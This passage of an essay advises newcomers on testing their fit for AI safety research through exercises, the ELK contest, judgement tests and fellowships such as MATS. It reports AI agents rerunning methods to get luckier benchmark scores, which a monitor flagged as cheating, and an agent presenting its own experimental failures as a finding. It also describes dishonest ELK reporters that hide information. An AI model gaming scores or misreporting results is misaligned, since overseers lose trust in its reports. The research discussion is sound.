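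For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method for the same benchmarks. They worked on seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas and each of the agents' winning scores was the best of roughly 150. Still, the agents did as well when they chose their own direction as when they started from a researcher's idea. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour.

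A beginner's throwaway project roughly consists of proposing a method, running a quick experiment and reading off a score. If the question already has a good benchmark, a higher score is no longer much evidence about the person who submitted it. A beginner whose first idea fails can also take some comfort from the study. On three of the seven faults, no researcher's idea improved every benchmark without damaging the model's general abilities, even though all of these researchers had already published on faults of this kind.

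Agents do worse on tasks without a ready-made score. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, and its staff grade the results by the standard they apply to employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models, and none met that standard on any task, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

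In an earlier round of the same tests, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that a careful beginner could have caught. It ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The AIs in that round were generally better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that needed judgement.

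Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, set agents a harder test. They gave them six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors rejected both attempts. The agents' automated reviews of their own drafts had identified many of the flaws that the authors later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. They dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. The test covered only two papers, and the human reviewers knew that AI had written the attempts, but the weaknesses resemble the ones Epoch found.

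A beginner who works with agents can therefore still learn about herself from which question she asks, which checks she demands and when she decides to stop. In the steering project, an agent might report that happiness rose from 4 to 8. If she asks to read the continuations, she will find the word "wonderful" repeated forty times. If the gain is half a point, she should ask for more runs and average them. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study sometimes reran an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, rather than to average the results. This made up two-thirds of the cases of cheating that a monitor caught, which occurred in 2.4% of the agents' attempts.

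Bowkis and colleagues worry about this problem on a much larger scale, where automated alignment research looks compelling but contains critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. A newcomer could test her own ability to spot errors by asking an agent to prepare ten small finished experiments and hide a mistake in some of them, then counting how many mistakes she finds and how many sound experiments she wrongly flags. She wouldn't need to write any code, and she could repeat the test a month later to see whether she had improved.

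AI help also changes who she should compare herself with. In 2025 Nanda noticed that his MATS fellows had become strikingly better within about six months, and he attributed a good part of that to better language models. Fit is relative to others in the field, who have the same tools. If her weekend project looks as good as a paper from 2023, she may still be no better suited to research than the typical applicant in 2026.

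She could switch the agent off to test her own programming more directly, but she would then be testing herself for a job that fewer people do. Nanda thinks researchers who don't use language models as a core part of their coding are making a mistake. For the basics, he doesn't mind how much help people have with the code as long as they can correctly explain the core of each technique. Being able to explain it is a sensible minimum for a short project too. She should also notice which parts of the work she enjoyed, because someone who loves writing code may find that supervising agents means she mostly checks code instead.

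## Short projects in mathematical theory and conceptual work

A beginner can run a model to check whether a steering vector makes it write more cheerfully, but has no similar way to test a theoretical or conceptual idea. In early 2022, when ARC was offering prizes for ideas on a theoretical problem, a machine learning engineer with about seven years' experience read the material for two hours and thought of two solutions. They came so easily that the engineer suspected a misunderstanding and didn't feel comfortable submitting them. A more confident person might have taken the same ideas as a reason to quit their job, but neither reaction has much to do with how good the ideas are.

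Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) that alignment theory has no natural feedback loops. He thought this made it very easy to spend years on "fake progress", writing down insights that only seem important. A short test of fit for such work therefore needs some way to check the results. In mathematics, this can be a proof or a counterexample, but an argument usually has to be checked by another person. That takes an expert's time, and the test's result is only as good as the expert's judgement.

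### Exercises for theory

One exercise is to work through a known theorem and then prove or refute a variant of it. A good candidate is a standard result about reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error to collect reward. Suppose engineers reward a robot only when it reaches a door, and it learns very slowly. They can give it hints by assigning every position a score Φ, higher near the door, and paying a bonus at each step:

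bonus = γ × Φ(next position) − Φ(current position)

Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number slightly below 1. The theorem is that these bonuses never change which behaviour is best. The proof is to add up the discounted bonuses over an endless run. The first term of each bonus cancels the second term of the next. If the scores stay within fixed limits, only −Φ(starting position) remains, which is the same whatever the robot does.

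Now suppose the robot stops after *T* steps. The bonuses then add up to:

γᵀ × Φ(final position) − Φ(starting position)

The theorem may fail because the robot can influence where it ends up, and a one-step example is enough to refute it. Let γ be 0.9. Going left earns a reward of 1 and ends at a position with a score of 0, while going right earns nothing and ends at a position with a score of 2. Left is better without the bonuses, by 1 to 0, but the bonuses make right better, by 1.8 to 1. These totals leave out the starting position's score, which lowers both equally. The beginner can then repair the theorem by setting every score to zero at the last step.

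This might take her an afternoon. She learns whether she can find the step where a proof uses an assumption, which someone who has only memorised the proof may be unable to do, and whether she likes spending hours this way. Recent mathematics graduates have an advantage, so she should compare herself with people of similar training. But the exercise doesn't need to be more advanced. Someone moving into theory spoke informally with more than 20 AI safety researchers, who mostly agreed that alignment theory rarely needs the deepest parts of graduate mathematics.

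A harder exercise is for someone testing her fit to attack an open problem for a fixed period, such as five days. She will almost certainly fail to solve it, but she can learn more from her notes than from the outcome if she records each attempt and what went wrong with it. Afterwards she can see whether she used what she learned from earlier attempts in later ones, and whether she found a special case that she could solve. Five days is too short to test for big ideas. One alignment researcher told a person who planned to try for eight weeks that large insights or significant progress usually took about three months. That person was also told that writing up the process matters more than writing up the results, because it makes a funder less likely to turn down someone capable.

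She can also look for a flaw in a published proposal. This suits a short test because she can often describe a flaw in a paragraph, and an expert can check it in minutes. ARC's contest relied on exchanges of this kind.

### The contest on eliciting latent knowledge

The contest used a version of Christiano's story about faked camera footage. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and its predictor forecasts what the cameras will show. If the chosen plan lets a thief take the diamond while the cameras still show it in place, the predictor has correctly forecast the false picture, so in some sense it has the information that the picture is false.

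To get at this information, the designers train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can grade its answers only in situations that people understand, and two different reporters would get perfect scores there. One translates the predictor's information into honest answers. The other reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the cameras fool people, which is when the answer matters. The problem of training the honest reporter is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

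ARC turned Christiano's research routine into a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a possible world in which that method produces the dishonest reporter. Entrants played the builder. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC offered $5,000 for a proposal that survived every counterexample published so far. A proposal that ARC hadn't considered could earn $50,000 if it seemed promising enough or if breaking it took a new idea. Entrants could win without solving the whole problem. They could also email an outline to find out whether they were on track, and ARC encouraged them to ask "dumb questions".

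Some entrants noticed that the dishonest reporter has to give the same answer whenever two videos look the same, while the honest one's answers change with what really happened. They proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. ARC's counterexample was a dishonest reporter that uses the predictor's internal state to pick at random among the stories that fit the video, so its answers vary in ways unrelated to the truth. ARC had already published this counterexample, so the best entries of this type got only an honourable mention.

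Other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task. ARC replied that the reporter could pass hidden information to the second AI through its choice of words, and again gave honourable mentions. Some entrants blocked this by limiting how the reporter could phrase its answers. ARC then had to imagine a reporter that hides the information in invented details the cameras can't check, such as events on the far side of the moon. ARC counted this as a substantial new assumption about the world and awarded prizes.

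ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. About one proposal in six won a prize, and none won $50,000.

The contest let people test their fit in roughly 20 to 30 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote ARC's technical report on the problem but didn't work there, guessed that someone like her could read it properly in ten hours and develop an idea in another ten, with a 50% chance of winning $5,000. Karnofsky spent 20 to 30 hours and would have won $15,000 if his seat on the board hadn't made him ineligible. One of ARC's two researchers suggested that people with a technical degree and no background in alignment might be a pretty good fit for alignment research if they produced a decent proposal after about ten hours of reading, ten of clearing up confusions and ten of looking for an idea, but stressed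 that a good researcher might fail to produce one in that time.

Karnofsky also warned that most people would spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules. Someone who gave up may therefore have lost patience with a dense document before reaching the research. One entrant commented on *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that they had spent a long time on ideas that seemed to lead nowhere, and weren't sure whether this was a sign that they were unsuited to alignment research.

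The grading was also uncertain. ARC said it had made many fuzzy judgement calls, with slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and that not winning a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value. One prize winner argued that ARC had no counterexample to another of their entries. After a long exchange, ARC's judge realised that they had been discussing the wrong submission. The judge thought the correct submission was more promising than some similar proposals, but still expected a counterexample to work.

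Entrants also drew on each other's ideas, which makes a prize weaker evidence of one person's ability. David Dalrymple, who won an early prize, estimated that he would have been about half as likely to have his idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He suggested that ARC give Viteri a quarter of the money.

Two of the winners went on to senior positions in AI safety. Sam Marks won $20,000, the largest first-round prize, while a PhD student at Harvard. His subject was *p*-adic Hodge theory, a branch of pure mathematics, according to his homepage, *Samuel Marks*. He joined MATS that summer, according to MATS's profile *Sam Marks*, and now leads a safety research team at Anthropic. Jacob Hilton won one first-round prize alone and shared another with Holly Mandel. He has a PhD in set theory and used to work at OpenAI, according to MATS's profile *Jacob Hilton*. He later joined ARC,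 where he served as executive director and is now vice-president of research.

These careers fit the idea that the contest picked out talent, but they are weak evidence for it. Both men had advanced training in mathematics, so they might have done as well without entering, and a prize from ARC may itself have helped them get their next positions. Winners who became prominent are also easier to trace. One early prize winner had much less experience, and wrote under *Prizes for ELK proposals* that they had been on the forum LessWrong for only about a month. The prize made this person want to try harder, so a test can also affect the career it is meant to predict by changing someone's motivation.

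The old entries still make a good exercise. ARC's summary sorts about 90% of them into families and gives ARC's counterexamples to each. A beginner can read a proposal, cover up ARC's reply, and spend up to an hour looking for a counterexample. If she finds the same one as ARC, she knows she has understood the task. If she finds a different one, she needs someone to check it, because beginners can get counterexamples wrong too.

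### What AI provers change

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. A model this strong could probably prove the theorem about the robot, refute the variant and repair it in a single reply. A correct written proof is therefore almost no evidence about the person who hands it in, unless someone watched them write it or can question them about it.

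A beginner testing herself has no reason to cheat by using a model. If she works without one, the exercise measures the same abilities as it did in 2022, but those abilities may make up less of the job. When Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, he advertised for an "automation lead" while also inviting researchers to get in touch. If models do more of the proving, theorists will probably spend more time choosing definitions and deciding whether a theorem bears on their problem. For example, a model can correctly prove that a robot's reward bonuses are harmless over an endless run, but engineers can still go wrong by relying on that result for a robot that stops after 100 steps.

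ELK is an even clearer case, because a prover needs a precise statement. Many entries were informal ideas, and part of the judge's job was to work out what an entrant meant.

Provers also make this kind of judgement quicker to test. For example, a beginner could spend a day trying to define what it means for an AI to hide information. She might start with "it could predict a fact and didn't mention it". She asks a model what this definition implies, and learns that it counts a weather forecaster as hiding something if he is asked about Tuesday and doesn't mention Wednesday. That is absurd, so she changes the definition and asks again. Before there were good provers, she might have needed weeks to work out the consequences of a more mathematical definition, and the test would mostly have measured her skill at proofs.

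She can check for herself any absurd consequence the model points out. But if the model finds no problems with the definition, she can't easily tell whether it has missed one.

### Exercises for conceptual work

Distilling means rewriting a difficult paper so that a newcomer can understand it much faster. In its early days, MATS ended a six-week work trial with a distillation, in which each participant explained and extended an earlier piece of research, usually a forum post. A chatbot can write a passable summary, so the revealing passages are those where the original is unclear and the distiller has to decide what its author meant. She can send those passages to the author and ask what she got wrong. A good distillation shows that she can understand and explain an argument, but it gives little evidence that she could have thought of it.

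Writing a critique is more demanding, especially if the author replies. In 2026 Christiano estimated a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. A critic objected that it made no sense to give the methods a 70–80% chance of continuing to work when Christiano had also described today's systems as not aligned with what people intend. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that people could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. That cleared up most of the critic's confusion, but they still disagreed about whether most current research does more than adjust the rewards that models get in training.

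A beginner can learn a lot from an exchange like this if she writes down beforehand how she expects the author to respond. If the reply surprises her, she had probably misunderstood the argument. Afterwards, she should be able to say which part of her objection survived. A critic who gives up the whole objection at the first reply, or won't give up any of it, will probably find conceptual research hard. If nobody replies, the beginner learns very little, since busy researchers ignore good critiques as well as bad ones.

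Comparing research agendas tests whether she can judge a whole line of work. For each agenda, she writes down what would have to be true for it to succeed, how likely she thinks that is, and what would show that it was failing. ARC's current programme depends on two bets. The first is that everything a neural network does has an explanation that people could in principle find. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network was. Christiano thinks the first is very likely and the second is less likely than not, and he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. If she sets her own odds before reading his, she can look harder at the points where they differ. She doesn't have to agree with him, but if she can't tell which bet is riskier, she doesn't understand the programme yet.

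People who prefer to be given a question can look for old application forms. *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* said applicants would have to answer the mentors' "potentially hard" questions, which anyone could read on the programme's website.

### Testing your own judgement

Independent researchers may go months without an expert's opinion of their work, so they have to judge its quality themselves every day. Someone who had just given notice at work, with savings for about three years, asked on a forum how to find out as quickly as possible whether they were suited to AI safety research. One reply suggested testing this judgement by skimming a range of research agendas, reading the first pages of some of the papers, and deciding which approach looks most likely to improve alignment and which one you could contribute to most. By this test, someone to whom the approaches all look the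 same is probably not suited to independent research.

This test takes a day or two and is worth doing, but it shows whether someone has opinions more reliably than whether those opinions are good. A beginner with strong but mistaken views would pass easily. Someone who can't tell the agendas apart may not know enough yet, and could try again after a month of reading before drawing any conclusion.

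To test her judgment of research proposals, a researcher could take 20 pairs that experts have already ranked, choose the better proposal in each pair, and count how often she agrees with the experts. Someone who guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, while someone who agrees with the experts 77% of the time in the long run would score that high about 70% of the time. Twenty pairs are enough to give her a useful hint, though she would learn little from a score of 12 or 13.

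In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) offer access on request to LMCA, a dataset of conceptual arguments that experts have rated. They built it to test AI models, but a person could use it to test themselves in the same way.

### How far expert judges agree

Matching experts' judgments is a sensible goal only if the experts agree with one another. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured expert agreement in *TASTE* while building a benchmark of how well AI models judge safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience to judge the proposals. For each question, four of the researchers scored every proposal from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs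 and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues then checked how often a judge's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair of judges, who had not joined the discussion. Random choices would match about half the time.

| Preferences compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
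| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% |

The last figure is based on fewer than 20 pairs. To get more pairs, Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different questions, again keeping only clear preferences from confident judges. The final benchmark has 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with its labels 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

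A beginner who sends her proposal to one researcher is closer to the top row of the table than to the benchmark. If scores follow a bell curve, the share of pairs on which two judges agree depends on the correlation *r* between their scores:

agreement = ½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

Agreement of 53% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average score of ten such judges would have a reliability of only about 0.5. The correlation is a rough estimate, and the data would also fit a value of zero or 0.2.

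Her own case is probably less bleak than this. One model wrote all the proposals and Baig and colleagues filtered them for quality, so many may have been about equally good. Judges would presumably agree more often about a mixture of strong and hopeless ones. The judges also had only about six minutes per proposal before the discussion, which a commenter on *TASTE* said was too little to form a considered opinion. But all the proposals were for empirical research, and experts may agree even less about conceptual work, where no experiment will settle who was right.

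The recorded discussions show why the judges disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both found it confusing. A beginner can reduce these problems by writing more clearly and asking the judge to restate the proposal. In 9% of cases a judge didn't know about relevant earlier work. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Clearer writing won't resolve these differences, so she should ask several people, find out how sure each one is, and pay more attention to their reasons than to their scores.

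Asking whether her proposal is good enough to pursue may also get her a more reliable answer than asking how it ranks. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and Evan Hubinger, who have very different views of what matters most, once guessed that they would rank the same grant applications quite differently but mostly agree on which ones deserved any funding. They didn't test this, but it fits the finding that judges agree more when the gap between two proposals is large.

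A beginner shouldn't let an AI model grade her proposal, even though it would take only seconds. The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the benchmark's labels 60% of the time, and the others were close to chance. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals. A beginner can still ask a model to look for confusing sentences and earlier work she has missed, because she can check those answers herself.

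## Trial collaborations, fellowships and paid trials

A researcher who works with a newcomer for a few weeks sees what she does when an experiment fails and how she reacts when a colleague says her idea is wrong. Reading her proposal for six minutes reveals almost nothing about her. The newcomer also learns these things about herself. She rarely would from a solo project, because someone who works alone chooses when to ask for criticism and can drop a project without telling anyone.

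### What other people bring out

*MATS 9 retrospective and advice* is a fellow's account of the MATS programme that ran from January to March 2026. Every Thursday, the fellow and a teammate had just under an hour to present the week's experiments to the fellow's mentors, Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic, and plan the next ones. The fellow valued the precise feedback but found it "a little soul-crushing" to learn that a full day's work had been hopeless from the start.

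A person's work on the Friday is good evidence of how she takes criticism. If a mentor points out that all her happy prompts are about holidays, she can rewrite the prompts, or leave them alone and admit the problem in the write-up. Repeated mistakes are another sign. The retrospective describes some errors in setting up experiments that its writer made more than once, each time sure that it was the last, and mild regret at not keeping a log of them.

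The same team spent about five of its twelve weeks on small exploratory experiments before it settled on a project. Someone working alone can stop after the first failed idea and call that sensible, and it may well be, since Nanda tells beginners to drop most projects after a sprint. A team member has to return with another idea the following week. This kind of persistence differs from repeating a doomed experiment, which a mentor will usually stop.

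Working with a mentor also shows how much supervision a person needs. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* says fellows can expect at least one hour a week with their mentor. In a report on the winter of 2023–24, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, who ran the programme, found that the median fellow's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them. In a 40-hour week, that leaves the fellow to decide what to do next for the other 38 hours. One fellow enjoyed the freedom of having a hands-off mentor but would have liked more involvement. Another, who worked remotely, had one 20-to-30-minute meeting a week near the end and felt mostly alone.

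A newcomer can measure her need for supervision by noting each time she gets stuck, how long she waits before asking for help, and whether she could have found the answer herself. Someone who stays stuck for three days between meetings may still do well in a team where the lead sits at the next desk, but she would probably struggle as an independent researcher.

### From a few spare hours to a full-time trial

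The smallest trial collaboration is a few weeks of help on somebody else's project. A newcomer who has reproduced a result might write to the paper's author and offer to run the same test on a newer model. At five hours a week for four weeks, this takes 20 hours of her time, but it also takes some of the researcher's, which is scarcer. When Rocket and colleagues surveyed MATS mentors, 95% said time spent on one more fellow would have slowed their own projects. A researcher is more likely to accept an offer that needs little explanation and has an end date, at which point both sides can decide whether to continue.

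Part-time programmes find a mentor for a newcomer. SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) is remote, and SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* invites people to use the programme to learn whether research is right for them. Many participants have no research experience. Mentors give 2 to 10 hours a week, according to *Mentor*, a 2025 listing that describes the programme as volunteer work. AI Safety Camp is also remote, but newcomers join a team under a project lead. The teams meet weekly and plan their own working hours.

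| Trial | Length | Hours a week | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help on someone's project | 2–4 weeks | About 5 | Usually none |
| SPAR | 3 months | 5–20 | None |
| AI Safety Camp, 2026 | 14 weeks | 10 | $1,000 per team member, if donations allow |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | 40 | $1,600 a week, plus housing, travel and weekday meals |

The camp's hours come from Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*. SPAR's lowest commitment is about 65 hours in total, less than two weeks of full-time work. That is enough to see how a person responds to a dozen rounds of comments, but they may not get far enough into the project to run into serious problems.

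Full-time fellowships such as MATS leave more room to fail and recover. LASR Labs puts people in teams of three or four to write a paper in 13 weeks. Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship. Anthropic's Fellows Program lets the company and the fellow judge each other while they work together.

Fellows also get resources that a beginner at home doesn't have. For winter 2027, MATS offers up to $16,000 a month for computing on its technical tracks. *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, a fellow's own account, concludes that paying for experiments out of a salary, as the fellow had expected to do, is largely impossible for serious work. The fellow also avoided two dead ends because others in the program mentioned over dinner that someone was already pursuing the same ideas. A person who made little progress alone might therefore do much better in a fellowship.

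Although the official figure is 40 hours, the same writer estimated that most fellows worked 10 to 12 hours each weekday and more at the weekend. Someone who finds that pace unbearable could mistake exhaustion for a dislike of research, when they might still be happy in an ordinary research job.

A trial at an employer comes closest to the job. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, planned an eight-week fellowship in AI governance for 2026. Fellows would choose or design a project in the first week and work on it for the other seven under the team's guidance. One of the main goals was to find full-time staff, according to *Announcing* (yams, Barnett and colleagues, 2025). At the end of such a trial, a person knows whether this team wants her. If it doesn't, the reason may be a tight budget or a stronger candidate, so she should ask whether the team would have hired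 her with more places.

Some employers use a much shorter paid trial. The MATS Residency supports experienced researchers for 6 to 24 months, and shortlisted candidates for the coming intake have an interview or a paid work test in December 2026. The pay lowers the candidate's cost, but the test can't show either side how they would work together over several months.

A trial collaboration can be worth doing even if it gives a vague answer about fit, because it may also produce a paper, contacts and a reference. The fellow on Turner and Cloud's team had no PhD or formal research experience and considered a good reference more valuable than time spent applying for jobs during the programme. Such benefits make up for some of the time a trial takes, but they also give people a reason to stay after learning that the work doesn't suit them.

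### Neel Nanda's staged selection

Nanda's route into MATS is a series of tests, each involving a different kind of work. Applicants first spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, and can spend up to two more hours writing a summary. He looks for a clear hypothesis, evidence for and against it, and good writing. He encourages applicants to use language models because they would use them in the job.

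Applicants work these hours unpaid. Nanda tries to make the task useful to people he rejects, and some have told him they enjoyed it so much they decided to pursue research. He spends time reading the write-ups, which let him see how people with no credentials do research, though he admits that his judgements at this stage are very noisy.

About 32 people go on to a paid, five-week online exploration phase. They spend three weeks part-time learning techniques and working together on projects that last a few days, then two weeks full-time on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda chooses whom to keep largely by how the sprints go. The sprint adds collaboration and more time to recover from a bad start. It still shows little about how someone works under close supervision, because one mentor can't give much individual attention to more than 30 people.

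About eight people continue to a twelve-week research phase in person. They again work in pairs, and each pair meets with Nanda for an hour and a half every week while writing a paper. By the third month, Nanda can see whether they use his advice and they can tell whether they still like the project.

The exploration phase is expensive. An older edition of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists an exploration stipend of $4,200 for people who continue to the research phase and $4,800 for those who don't, and a research stipend of $14,400. At those rates, stipends cost about $149,000 for 32 people in the five-week exploration phase and about $115,000 for eight people in the twelve-week research phase. Housing and computing add to the cost of the research phase, but MATS still spends a large sum on people who will not continue.

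In return, the exploration phase saves Nanda time. Four pairs take six hours of scheduled meetings a week, or 72 hours over the twelve weeks. If he took all 32 people straight into the research phase, the 16 pairs would take 24 hours a week, on top of leading a team at Google DeepMind.

Participants can benefit from the sprint even if Nanda doesn't keep them. In the summer 2025 round, five people found other MATS mentors through the exploration phase, and he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's who now works at Anthropic, interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda can't take, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page. Some participants still find the competition stressful.

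The schedule also helps people with jobs. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, put the exploration phase between February 2 and March 6, final decisions in mid-March and the start of the research phase on June 1. Someone who could take two weeks of leave for the sprint could wait for an offer before resigning. The three part-time weeks may be difficult too, because most of the group's events are between 5 and 8 p.m. in Britain, which is the middle of the night in much of Asia, although people can skip them.

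### Why the result is hard to interpret

A fellow who has a bad three months may be unsuited to research, or she may have had the wrong mentor. Rocket and colleagues quote a fellow who realised too late that a mentor wanted only code, not discussion of the larger question. Someone with good research taste would have had little chance to show it under that mentor.

Mentors also leave different amounts of the work to the fellow. The MATS programme page for summer 2026 lists one stream in which mentors set a project's direction and the fellow decides how to carry it out. In another, dozens of researchers pitch projects, and fellows get about a week to try some before choosing. Conmy likes to be closely involved and finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast. A quick programmer who can't yet choose good problems could do well with him but badly on Turner and Cloud's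 team, which spent five weeks looking for an idea.

How well someone does in a trial also depends on its topic. One MATS stream in agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act, describes fit as roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill. Someone who struggles there because she can't follow the proofs could still be good at conceptual work that needs fewer of them. Fixed end dates also bias trials in favor of empirical work, because an empirical project can usually produce some result in three months, while a conceptual researcher may spend most of that time discovering that the question was confused.

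A mentor who reads an excellent report by two people can't easily tell which of them thought of the decisive experiment. A weak partner can also make a strong partner's ability hard to see. Before starting, the two could agree to take turns choosing the next experiment and to record who suggested what, so that each has some evidence about their own judgement.

Fellows may also hide problems. Rocket and colleagues found that some hesitated to ask their mentor for help because the same person would decide whether they could continue. A fellow who holds back looks more independent than she is, until the project stalls. MATS gives fellows a research manager, a staff member who meets them weekly and can discuss such problems. A manager who works with several fellows under the same mentor can also tell whether they are all having the same trouble.

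### Two short trials under different mentors

An invented example shows why changing mentors can be worth more than staying longer. Suppose 40% of the variation in the results of twelve-week trials comes from lasting differences between people, 40% from the mentor, topic and partner, and 20% from luck that changes from week to week. The reliability of one trial is then 0.4.

Suppose each person instead does two six-week trials, with a new mentor, topic and partner in the second. Averaging the results halves the variance from those three things, from 40 to 20. The variance from luck stays at 20 because the total working time is the same. Lasting differences now account for 40 out of 80, so the reliability is 0.5. If everyone had stayed with the same mentor and project for 24 weeks, only the variance from luck would have halved, to 10, and the reliability would have been 40 out of 90, or 0.44.

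The real proportions are unknown, and the calculation leaves out the time spent getting started, which two short trials require twice. *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* is by someone who had never used a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI experiments, and who went through several set-ups before finding a decent one. If a beginner spends two weeks of every trial learning new tools and a new topic, she has eight useful weeks left in two six-week trials and ten in one twelve-week trial. Six weeks may also be too short to recover from a serious failure.

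Part-time programmes let a newcomer compare research directions before committing to one. She could do one SPAR project on model internals and another on theory the following term, then apply for a full-time fellowship in whichever went better. SPAR has also let people take on several projects at once, and its organisers would check on anyone who committed to more than 30 hours a week. Simultaneous projects are easier to compare because she is equally tired during both. Some fellows at ARC work with more than one mentor during a single stay.

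If she mainly wants to test her fit, a little-known mentor with time to comment on her work is probably a better choice than a famous one. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that 249 people applied for the program's most popular project in autumn 2025 and five for its least popular. Rejection from a project is much weaker evidence of poor fit than a bad trial, since mentors often want a specific skill and turn down strong people who lack it.

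At the end of each trial, she can ask the mentor how far a typical newcomer would have got with the same project. This is better than asking whether she did well, because a polite mentor will say yes, and because the comparison allows for a topic that turned out to be hopeless. If two mentors independently make the same complaint, it probably reflects something about her rather than the mentor or the project.

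### Who can afford a trial

The main objection to choosing researchers by trial is that trials favour people who can work without pay or leave a job. Montoya (2025), in *August 2025 review*, describes preparing a MATS application at night while coursework deadlines piled up and reproductions failed. Someone with a free week could have done the same task rested. Nanda limits the hours applicants spend on the task but lets them study for as long as they like beforehand, so a person with three free months still has an advantage.

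Selectors can therefore mistake free time for talent, and candidates can make the same mistake about themselves. Slow progress in a trial done in the evenings after work is weaker evidence of poor fit than slow progress in a full-time trial.

The most direct remedy is to pay people. Twenty-four people received $4,800 for Nanda's training phase in the winter of 2023–24, while 15 others took part without a stipend because there wasn't enough money. Rocket and colleagues asked former fellows what they would have accepted, and the average was $2,160 a month. About 35% said they would have come for nothing. The programme then cut its stipend from $40 an hour to $30, which made room for about 18 more fellows.

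That survey covered only fellows, so it left out the people who matter most to the objection, those for whom the stipend was too low. Rocket and colleagues acknowledge this, and had heard of one person who would have applied if the pay had been higher. Some of the fellows who would have accepted little pay had savings or a job to return to. MATS has since gone back to $40 an hour. AI Safety Camp has less to spend and planned to pay project leads first, then team members in low-income countries, then everyone else who said a stipend would help. Its $1,000 for team members works out at about $7 an hour, which may cover some bills but won't replace a wage.

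Part-time formats let people keep their income. A software engineer can do SPAR for five hours a week without telling her employer, but a parent who works full-time may not have even that much time. Fellowships are less flexible. MATS allows 20 hours a week only for exceptionally strong candidates with other major responsibilities. People who need a US visa can't do MATS part-time in Berkeley. They can do it remotely or from London, but MATS doesn't provide British visas.

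Transition grants pay living costs during a move into a new field, and are meant for people who can't keep their old job during a trial. Many fellows in the 2023–24 MATS programme applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on AI risk, for money to continue afterwards. They could base their applications on research plans written at MATS and had a mentor to vouch for them, whereas someone who needs a grant for a first trial has neither. The MATS Residency has a track for people from neighbouring fields, but it expects them to be experienced researchers already.

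MATS now arranges funding of $7,680 a month for fellows it accepts for a 6- to 12-month extension. This gives them time to look for a suitable job before their savings run out. It is less help to someone deciding whether to resign from a job to attend the first twelve weeks, because she can't count on an extension. Unless her employer grants her leave, she has to give up her job to test her fit for alignment research.

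## How well work tests predict job performance

Few employers can watch every promising applicant for three months, so many set a work test instead, a graded task that imitates the job and usually takes a few hours. Psychologists call these tests work samples and have studied them in ordinary jobs for decades. For example, an applicant for a repair job might fix a series of faulty electric motors while an examiner scores the work.

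### How a validity study works

Researchers usually measure a test's predictive validity by correlating applicants' scores with supervisors' later ratings of their work. In the cleanest studies, the employer doesn't use the scores in hiring and hides them from supervisors, so the scores can't influence the ratings.

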